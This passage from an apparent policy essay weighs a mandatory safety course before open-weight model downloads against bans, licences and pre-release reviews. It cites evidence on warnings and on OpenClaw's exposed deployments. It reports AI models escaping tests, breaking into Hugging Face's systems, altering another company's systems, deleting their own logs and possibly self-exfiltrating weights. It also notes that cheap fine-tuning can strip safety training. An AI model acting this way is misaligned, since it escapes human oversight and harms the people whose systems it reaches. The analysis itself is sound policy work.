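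Andrew Dickson, who has written two essays on the risks of open models, argues that nobody has a workable plan for preventing a loss of control in them. In the first, from 2025, he disputes a view he had heard from several AI safety researchers, that the danger lies mainly inside the leading AI companies. Those researchers expected the companies to stay well ahead of open models, report any alarming behaviour and give governments time to stop dangerous releases. Dickson doubts that companies would report it, and points out that researchers do not agree on what would count as alarming. He adds that other developers could keep releasing models, and that policymakers have not committed to stopping them.

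Dickson is equally doubtful about a ban. It would have to be global, because a loss of control in one country could harm all the others, and governments might have less than a year to negotiate it before open models caught up. Weights could still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. He compares the task to stopping film piracy, which has survived decades of enforcement, and concludes that preventing nearly all access would require severe penalties and extreme surveillance. He does not want this, because he values open models as a check on the power of a few large companies.

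His second essay, from February 2026, adds that the usual protections for closed models, such as trained refusals and monitoring, do not carry over to open ones.

Dickson's argument supports a search for measures between a ban and doing nothing. A download gate is one candidate, though he does not propose it or any other form of safety education. One of his examples shows the limits of a gate. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but a lack of information was plainly not why its developer gave that instruction.

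A less complete ban might need much less surveillance than Dickson fears. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users depend on hosts such as Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, and that US law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to go. This also supports a gate, because a careless firm probably gets its models from a mainstream host, and a rule for hosts could reach it without anyone monitoring private computers.

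A ban would also take away models that people use for good purposes, including defence. In one of the escapes from testing mentioned earlier, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, leading American models refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China. A five-minute course would hardly have delayed that work, but a ban would have prevented it, and a review lasting weeks might have too. However, the incident is also a problem for supporters of education, because OpenAI was running the models in an internal test with lowered safety requirements, and its staff surely knew more about loss of control than any short course would teach.

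Other proposals also fall short of a ban but ask more of developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, wants companies to convince a regulator that their systems are safe before release, as drug makers do. In an interview reported in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he put the cost of getting a drug approved at about a billion dollars. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* raises the possibility of an agency reviewing and approving model licences before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make a model's openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might eventually go only to verified users with approved purposes. Requiring safety education before download could work alongside any of these and is much cheaper, but it leaves the model itself unchanged.

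How much a gate could achieve depends partly on how common dangerous carelessness is. Suppose, for illustration, that careless users would cause one serious incident every five years on average, and that education halved the rate. If incidents happened independently, the chance of at least one in a given year would fall from about 18 percent to 10 percent, which would easily justify a few minutes of each user's time. If careless users would instead cause ten incidents a year, halving the rate would prevent many of them, but the yearly chance of at least one would still exceed 99 percent. If a single incident could be catastrophic, as Dickson fears, a gate would not be nearly enough in that case.

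## The case against, from defenders of openness and from advocates of stronger controls

Defenders of openness can argue that mandatory safety education would burden legitimate users, conflict with open-source principles and help large companies. Advocates of stronger controls can argue that a course is much too weak for severe risks and would give developers an excuse for reckless releases. Most of these critics were writing about bans, licences or government reviews rather than courses, so some of their arguments apply to mandatory education better than others.

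### Open source and click-through assent

Whether software counts as open source depends largely on its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria for licences, the tenth of which is that no provision may depend on "any individual technology or style of interface".

According to the accompanying note, this criterion is aimed at licences that require an explicit action to show agreement, such as clicking "I agree" before a download. People also share software through file transfers, disc collections and mirror sites, where nobody can make the recipient click anything, and the software may run on a machine that cannot show a pop-up. A conforming licence must allow for both possibilities. The Initiative points out that the notes are not part of the Definition, but they are good evidence of the criterion's purpose.

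The tenth criterion applies to licences, not websites. A developer could publish a model under the Apache 2.0 licence on a host that showed everyone a course first. The licence would presumably still conform, because anyone with a copy could pass it on without the course. The conflict begins when the licence requires the same gate for every copy passed on, as PhysioNet's terms do for a model trained on its hospital records. A clause requiring every repackager to show the course would probably break the tenth criterion. It might also break the seventh, which gives everyone who receives a copy the same rights without having to accept another licence.

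Policymakers would therefore have to choose between a gate that complies with the Definition but stops working once someone uploads a copy elsewhere, and one that covers every copy but means the model is no longer open source. A licence could still include a paragraph warning about loss of control, although nobody would have to read it. The Initiative allows similar reminders about export laws, as long as the licence does not impose the restrictions itself.

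This objection is weak for a model like Llama, because Meta's licence already breaks the sixth criterion by forbidding some uses. It matters more for the many popular models with permissive open-source licences.

### Researchers and users with few alternatives

In 2024 NTIA asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. Hugging Face replied that giving a more diverse set of people access to models, especially people with no ties to the developer, can make AI safer overall. Some research requires the weights. For example, to measure a model's energy use, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. Having the weights also makes it cheaper to develop new safety tests, because researchers can try many variations on their own machines. Results from a closed model are harder to reproduce, since the company can change the model at any time.

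Requiring a course before access would add a step for these researchers, many of whom know the risks better than whoever wrote the course. Someone comparing forty models might have to take forty courses, and repeat some of them when the developers updated their risk text.

However, Hugging Face does not object to gating itself. It told NTIA that gated repositories can balance easy access for legitimate researchers with a limited release, and it requires documentation for anything on its site downloaded more than 10,000 times. It presents gating as a way for developers to decide how widely to share a model. Its submission does not discuss compulsory education, but a rule that took this decision away from developers would fit poorly with its approach.

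Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. He is especially concerned about countries with little computing power. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model that runs on an ordinary server may be the most practical way to have AI under local control. A course that was available only in English or required an institutional email address would be hardest on these users.

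His evidence comes from much harsher restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips despite US export controls. People have far less reason to evade a five-minute course than a ban. But evading the course would take almost no effort if an ungated copy of the same model appeared next to the original in search results.

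Gomes does support other controls. He wants AI chips to have security features that would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. This would be far more intrusive than a course, but it could reach people who had never gone through an access check.

### An advantage for large companies

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) makes the best-developed argument that safety rules concentrate power. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. AI developers could satisfy a regulator who demanded such a guarantee only by keeping their models to themselves and offering the public a restricted service. The companies' staff would still have the full models, which are more powerful than the service and useful for building better ones. Howard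 expects this advantage to grow until a few companies hold power that the rest of society cannot check. A board that licensed developers would make this concentration of power worse, because incumbents could influence who was allowed to compete with them.

Most of this does not apply to an education requirement, since everyone who finishes the course gets the full model. But the worry about incumbents still applies to whoever writes the test.

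A narrower argument applies more directly to a condition on release. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model (publishing its weights) from deploying it (using it in a product or service). Big technology companies mostly deploy their models without releasing them, so laws aimed at release do not hurt them and may help them against open competitors. The essay therefore recommends legislating only on deployment.

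A download gate covers only models that are released for download. If a small logistics firm is choosing between an agent it can download and one it can rent from a closed provider, the gate requires a course for the first but not the second, even though the firm could give either agent the same administrator password. This is awkward for proponents because the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved the companies' own models.

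In July 2026, companies made a broader case about competition in an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argued that open weights prevent customers from being locked into one provider and let them keep control of their data, according to the text reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). The letter had 235 corporate signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many of them would benefit commercially from cheap open models, though OpenAI, which mainly sells access to closed ones, also signed. More than 200 startups sent a separate letter that week, warning that restrictions on foreign models could weaken small American firms and create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

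The companies behind both letters were trying to prevent bans and similar restrictions, and a short course would be much easier for them to accept. Smaller developers could still reasonably object that testing a model, writing accurate risk statements and updating them takes about as much work for a team of two as for Meta, and a team of two has much less time for it.

### What proponents can tell defenders of openness

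Howard himself supports some disclosure. He suggests that regulators could require developers to explain how they built a model, and compares this to nutrition labels, which inform people without stopping them from eating junk food. The comparison supports a notice, and perhaps an acknowledgement, better than a tested course. Proponents can say that anyone willing to spend a few minutes on a course could still get the model, but shoppers do not have to pass a test on the label before buying food.

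Proponents could also reduce the burden by limiting the requirement to highly autonomous models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* accepts that targeted restrictions may be less burdensome than broad ones, although it also records a claim that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Passing the course once could cover many similar models, with a short supplement for unusual risks. A public body could translate the course and provide templates so small developers would not have to start from scratch.

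Policymakers could remove the advantage for closed models by requiring the same training of anyone who gives a powerful agent broad permissions, whether they downloaded it or rented it. In a related proposal, Howard would require people who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose this, and would require safety checks before some connections. Training people when they grant permissions would reach the engineer who sets them, who may not be the person who downloaded the model. But if the model runs on a private server, no host can withhold access, so the requirement would depend on inspections or on people's honesty.

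Even with all of these changes, a gate that ties every download to a named account would create a list of who has which model, and a future government could demand the list or make the test much harder. Someone could oppose the gate for this reason even if they considered five minutes a trivial burden. Proponents could delete the records quickly, as Embry-Riddle does for the drone test, but they would then lose the safety alerts and the evidence after accidents that make a gate attractive.

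### Too weak for severe risks

The same NTIA consultation drew the opposite complaint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, wants developers to publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. It thought the models of 2024 probably posed no risk of catastrophe from loss of control, and it counted outside research as a reason to keep them more open, but it was concerned about the precedent for later systems.

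The Institute points out that anyone can use released weights, "no matter how malicious or incautious". Education is meant for the incautious users, but it might not be enough even for them. Future models may be able to copy their own weights to a place where nobody can monitor them, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The Institute thinks major developers may eventually learn to prevent this, but smaller organisations may be unable to take the same precautions. A ten-person company might learn from a course that it needs isolated servers and constant monitoring, but still be unable to afford them.

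A course can also teach only what is known at the time, and the Institute notes that people may later find that a model has abilities nobody predicted. An alert would help only if someone noticed the new ability before it did damage and the developer could still reach the people running the model.

The Institute's most serious argument is that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on members of the public who have not consented to them. Downloaders who acknowledge a risk accept it only for themselves, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control never see the form. Better-informed downloaders may take more care to protect the public, but the public still has not consented to the risk.

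*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, adds that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often fail to detect the damage. A conscientious user who retested the model, as the specimen gate advises, might therefore get a clean result and trust the model too much.

### Verified access and review before release

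*Beyond the Binary* accepts open access for most models. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the paper recommends letting only credentialed researchers download it. Its examples are dbGaP and UK Biobank, repositories that give approved researchers access to sensitive biomedical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't obtain the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

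A more formal plan comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, who want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to assign each system to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, with stricter terms for more capable systems | Open or gated |
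| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Not publicly downloadable |

The assessors would look at a system's capability, autonomy, intended use and safety record, and at the stakes in the field where people use it. The highest tier that any of these indicates would apply. Autonomy is scored from 0 to 4, and a level 3 system operates for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions. The agent in the specimen gate would probably reach that level and move towards the frontier tier. In that case nobody could download it, even after taking a course.

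Toh and Jain also express the plan in mathematics. They let X stand for the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted anonymous downloads, and require that

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where B is the widest permissible access. B does not rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the stakes in the field (D) increase, and it does not fall as the usage and safety indicator (S) improves. They give no numbers for B, so this is a way of stating the principle rather than a method for calculating access. None of the variables represents what the user knows. Registration, identity checks and use policies all appear in the stricter part of the exploration tier, but a safety course does not.

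Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that the US government should review open-weight models before release, as it does closed ones, and ban those that fail. He cites Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems during testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt the model from the same tests.

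Critics of such reviews say they are pointless for open models, because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that behaves well in review may behave badly once someone modifies it. Toh and Jain cite research in which the compute to undo the safety training of a large Llama 2 model cost less than $200. A useful review would therefore have to include a determined attempt to remove the safeguards, which Toh and Jain recommend.

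Some developers have begun making their models less dangerous before release. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship. The Chinese government had recently proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Removing an ability from a model protects against all types of user, at least until someone restores it, while a safety course works only on people who are willing to learn from it. These changes also weaken the claim that American controls are futile because Chinese companies will always publish everything.

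Advocates of stronger controls could reasonably fear that education would replace those controls. A developer whose new model has performed badly in a few autonomy tests would ordinarily have to choose between releasing it, fixing it and holding it back. Under an education requirement, the developer could release the model to people who complete a course and say that it has informed everyone of the risks. Legislators who want to avoid a fight with the industry could likewise choose education over stronger controls. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often this would happen, but the temptation would be strongest for the models that most needed fixing.

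### What proponents can tell advocates of stronger controls

Proponents can answer that a course and a review can be combined. *The AI Driver's Licence* describes its proposal as one slice in a "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes and several together stop more accidents than any one alone. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends AI literacy programmes alongside its access controls. A model that passes a strict review will still carry some risk, which a course could help users manage.

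A course would also be quicker to introduce. The US government's voluntary reviews do not cover open-weight models, so for now American users are not choosing between a course and a government review of these models. Stronger controls also have gaps. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

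The Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard covers gaps in the others, applies only if the safeguards have different gaps. Someone who gets a model from an ungated copy avoids the course, the identity check and the licence agreement together, so adding a course to the other two would do little to stop them. A course would add more when combined with measures that change the model itself.

To keep the course from becoming an excuse for reckless releases, a law could state that completing it never counts as evidence that a model is safe enough to publish. The developer would have to pass any safety review as if the course requirement did not exist. This would largely prevent the developer from using the course as an excuse in a formal review, but a company could still cite it in publicity, and a legislature could still adopt the course requirement and never establish a safety review.

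### Where the views part

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

**Share of harm averted = (share of harm from users who pass the gate) × (share of that due to ignorance) × (share who learn and remember) × (share who then act in a way that prevents harm)**

Two cases show how it works. All of the numbers are invented.

| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm from users who pass the gate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
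| Share of that due to ignorance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share who learn and remember | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share who then act in a way that prevents harm | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Share of harm averted** | **1.2%** | **6.7%** |

Suppose a model released without a gate would cause 1,000 units of harm. In the pessimistic case, people who would pass the gate cause 500 of these units, 200 of them through ignorance. Users who learn and remember the lesson would have caused 60 of those 200, and those who also act on it prevent 12. In the optimistic case, the corresponding figures are 800, 320, 224 and about 67.

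Both results are low because every step loses people, even when no single number looks bad. Education is also limited to preventing harm caused by ignorance. If that is 40 percent of the total, a course that reached every user and changed everyone's behaviour would still leave 60 percent.

Defenders of openness doubt that the gate would cover much of the harm, since people can get copies elsewhere. They also object that the formula leaves out the burden on legitimate users, which falls on all of them whether or not they would have caused any harm. Advocates of stronger controls doubt that ignorance explains much of the most severe harm. They expect that harm to come from malicious users, from organisations that cannot afford precautions, or from abilities that nobody knew about. If someone deliberately tells an agent to escape human control, the share of harm due to ignorance is zero, so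 the course has no benefit. Proponents put more weight on ordinary carelessness, and hope that a well-designed course can raise the shares of users who learn the precautions and act on them.

People who agree on the 6.7 percent figure could still disagree about what to do. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the gate reduced that risk by 6.7 percent, the chance would fall to about 0.93 in 1,000. A proponent would think that reduction worth a few minutes of each user's time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would presumably say that nobody should release such a model.

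The formula probably overstates a gate's benefit in one respect. It assumes that users who learn would otherwise have caused as much harm, on average, as users who do not. If the most reckless people are also the ones who click through without reading, the true benefit would be lower.

It also leaves out harm that the gate might cause. Some users may feel safer after passing a test and give an agent more freedom. Others may switch to an ungated model with weaker safeguards, as Gomes's argument suggests. If these two effects together added harm equal to 2 percent of the original total, harm would show a net rise of 0.8 percent in the pessimistic case and would still fall by 4.7 percent in the optimistic case.

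Some benefits, such as later safety alerts and fixes that developers make while preparing a course, are also missing because they do not depend on what users remember.

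## Whether people read and heed warnings

Nobody appears to have tested a safety warning on people who download model weights, so any estimate of how many users would learn from a gate and then act on it is a guess. Researchers have tested warnings in browsers, phone apps, chatbots and coding agents, and have measured how many people read licences. In this research, plain text does badly, while warnings that interrupt people at the moment of danger and make the safe choice easy do much better.

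A warning can fail at several points. People may not look at it, or may read it without understanding it. They may understand it but think it applies to someone else, or accept that it applies to them and carry on anyway. It matters which of these a study measured, because people read and understood some of the warnings below without changing their behavior.

### Licences and terms of service

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was reading and understanding the terms, since finding them took almost no effort.

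The researchers were testing a theory that a few careful buyers are enough to keep sellers honest, because sellers do not want to lose them. So few people read software licences that the theory looks doubtful there. Careful buyers would help even less with AI models. A buyer who rejects an unfair refund clause might get better terms for everyone, but an engineer who limits one agent's permissions does not change the permissions other companies give their agents.

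Those shoppers had to look for the licence, whereas a gate puts its text in front of the user. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested something closer to a gate by asking 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes, and readers spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should have taken 16 minutes. Ninety-eight percent missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and that took their first-born child as payment.

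Jeff Sovern, who writes about consumer law, says the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. They had little reason to treat the sign-up as a serious decision, so the 98 percent figure may not apply to engineers choosing a model for work. The reading times are more useful. The four risk statements in the specimen gate total about 70 words and would take less than 20 seconds to read at the speed Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch assumed. Someone who spent 51 seconds on them could read them twice. Meta's licence and acceptable use policy are much more like NameDrop's terms.

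Shortening the text would solve only part of the problem. Participants who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, and many saw policies as a nuisance they had to get past to use the service. A developer that shortens its own safety material still can't control how much else its users have to agree to.

In four studies of contracts formed through fraud, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that clauses people had ignored when signing still had a significant psychological effect on them afterwards, to their disadvantage. Acknowledging a risk statement might have a similar effect. An employee who had clicked through one might blame themselves for an accident and never report a flaw that the developer should have fixed. This is speculative, but it would reduce the safety alerts that proponents hope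 to get from a gate.

### Whether mandated disclosure can work at all

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known argument that mandated disclosure fails as regulation. A disclosure helps only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and people then read, understand and use them. People also face so many disclosures that they could not attend to them all even if each one were excellent. A lawmaker who adds another sees its benefits but overlooks the attention it takes from the rest.

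The evidence on contracts fits this argument well, and the most constructive reply is to disclose much less. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* considers it unworkable to expect consumers to read their contracts. It proposes letting sellers enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they disclosed it in a warning box with a standard border supplied by the government. To prevent overuse of the box, sellers would leave out terms that consumers already expect and list the others in order of importance to consumers.

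A gate could follow the same rule. The developer would leave out a statement that the model may produce harmful content, because hardly anyone would find it surprising, and would start with the fact that the model deleted its own logs in the developer's tests when it had administrator access. Someone would have to find out what downloaders already expect, perhaps with a survey, but the text would be shorter and more informative.

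Another reply, from Chae and colleagues, is that people who download models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. Browser makers have some evidence on this and, more broadly, on whether interrupting people with a warning can change what they do.

### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing, but allowed it. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through. The last row covers SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that its connection to a website is private.

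| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The low click-through rates here contradict earlier laboratory studies, which had mostly found that people ignored such warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40 percent of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The field data came from people who had agreed to share their browsing statistics and who may not be typical, but they faced real websites and real consequences.

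Accuracy probably explains part of the difference between the rows. Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless website was misconfigured. People who have seen many false alarms have good reason to doubt the next one. A gate that shows the same warning about loss of control for every model on Hugging Face would have this problem, because the warning would be a false alarm for almost all of them.

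Of the users who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox's. A developer who puts the important risks behind a link to the model card should expect almost no one to see them.

Requiring extra clicks did not clearly stop people from dismissing warnings either. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, and 84 percent of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. People dismissed Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, more often than Firefox's, which took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks are unlikely to change their minds. Splitting an acknowledgement into four checkboxes might therefore achieve little.

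The results also cast doubt on the reply from Chae and colleagues. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent on Windows. People using an experimental version of Chrome clicked through 54.8 percent of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warning. Akhawe and Felt did not measure skill directly, and some of these users may have been right to think their computers were safe. Still, people who download models probably have more in common with Linux users than with the average person online, so they may understand a warning better yet be more willing to ignore it.

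### What changed when Chrome redesigned its warning

Google then tried to fix Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to avoid it. They replaced text full of terms like "certificate" with a short paragraph saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced".

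In June and July 2014 they gave these changes to some users of pre-release versions of Chrome, in different combinations:

| Text | Design | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. After Google released the grey version to everyone, users heeded 62 percent of warnings, up from 37 percent, and they still heeded 61 percent several months later.

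People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and gave two possible answers. After reading the new text, 49.2 percent chose the right answer, about the same as guessing, compared with 37.7 percent for the old Chrome text. When asked which information was at risk on a particular website, most people overestimated the danger.

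The team had followed advice from earlier research on warnings, including product warnings, and found that some of it conflicted. Researchers recommend text that is brief and simple, but also specific and complete. Product research also suggests giving an instruction. For example, people are more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". Information alone may do little, and people do not always choose healthier food after reading a nutrition label. This weakens Howard's comparison between AI disclosures and nutrition labels, at least if the aim is to change behavior.

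The specimen gate has the same weakness. It states four risks but doesn't tell the user what to do about them until the questions begin. An instruction such as "Give the model its own account, with access only to the files it needs" would probably do more good than a statement that there may be nobody else monitoring it.

### How warnings wear off

Habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen repeatedly, could undermine even a good warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Anthony Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the week.

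They also tested warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example by adding a symbol, turning the background red or jiggling. People tuned these out more slowly. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the five-day experiment, found that the advantage lasted all week.

Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings* describes a three-week field experiment, run because the study's brain scans couldn't show whether people act more safely. Participants saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. By the end, nearly 80 percent of those who saw warnings whose design changed were still behaving safely, compared with 55 percent of those who saw the same design every time.

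Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. A host that asks returning users to read new risk information should therefore make it look different from the old text, because they will probably not read a revised paragraph in the usual box.

Habituation matters more the more often people encounter gates. Felt and colleagues think that most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, which may be why the new design kept working. Gates on popular models are rare today, and someone who encounters one every few months would have little chance to get used to it. A law that put a gate on every model would make these encounters common. Apart from the burden on users, this is probably the best argument for limiting the requirement to highly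 autonomous models.

### Warnings about chatbots

Recent experiments have tested warnings about AI itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The third saw this label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

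The unlabelled chatbot moved people's views by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the shift was 13.1 points, so the label had essentially no effect, even though 97.8 percent of those who saw it remembered it. With the instructions displayed, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The simple label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In all three groups, at least 98 percent of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The longer disclosure gave them new information about the conversation they were about to have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that its effect might weaken with repetition. They measured attitudes immediately after the chat, so the results do not show whether people would remember the lesson a month later.

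Specific warnings do not always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that flattered people about real conflicts in their lives. Each of the 2,610 participants saw either no label, a label saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

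Both of the stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But the experiment found no reliable change in how right people thought they had been, or in their willingness to apologise and make things better. It could not rule out a small benefit, because part of the plausible range of effects for the stronger warnings went past what the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. Even so, participants had the warning on screen throughout the conversation, and a download gate seems unlikely to get more attention than that.

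Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations, one of which is that people accept that a bias exists but think it affects others. The same could easily happen with loss of control. An engineer might agree that AI agents sometimes escape their limits but still believe that an agent doing routine work on company invoices will not. A developer could try to counter this by asking what the user plans to do and showing a relevant warning, such as one about cloud permissions for someone who plans to run the model as an agent.

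Without a common standard, developers differ widely on when to warn. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. About 11 percent contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was below 2 percent for 21 of the models and 91 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The audit did not test whether anyone heeded the disclaimers, but it suggests that a voluntary gate would vary widely between developers.

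### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents give some idea of how people respond to warnings that come much closer to the dangerous act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has often asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

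Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

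Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated replacement for the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers were also working in an environment made for the study, where they had little to lose. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may partly be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the least careful ones. Still, most testers let the command through even though they could see exactly what it was and could have stopped it by refusing. It seems optimistic to expect more care from someone who clicked on a general statement at download.

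Users paid more attention to some requests than to others, and rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Plans appear less often than single commands and are probably more interesting to read, and people have opinions about how to do their own work. This suggests that an agent should ask about a few important decisions, such as whether it may have administrator access for the whole project, and leave routine commands to automatic checks.

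### The OpenClaw acknowledgement

The closest existing example of an AI safety acknowledgement is in OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on the user's device. Users instruct the agent mainly through messaging apps, and it can read files and take actions. In OpenClaw's published code, the user must answer yes during setup to "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The default answer is no, and setup stops unless the user changes it.

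The warning above this question is better than most because it is short, gives instructions, and appears while the user is making the relevant decisions. According to a copy posted in *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, it says that a bad prompt can trick the agent into doing unsafe things. It tells people who are not comfortable with basic security not to run the program, and to get experienced help before exposing it to the internet. It also recommends running the agent in a sandbox, keeping passwords and other secrets where the agent cannot reach them, and checking security regularly.

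Many people nevertheless set OpenClaw up unsafely. By default the program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for anyone who needs remote access. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 copies on the public internet on January 31, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 and rated 63 percent of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that attackers could have taken complete control of more than 12,000.

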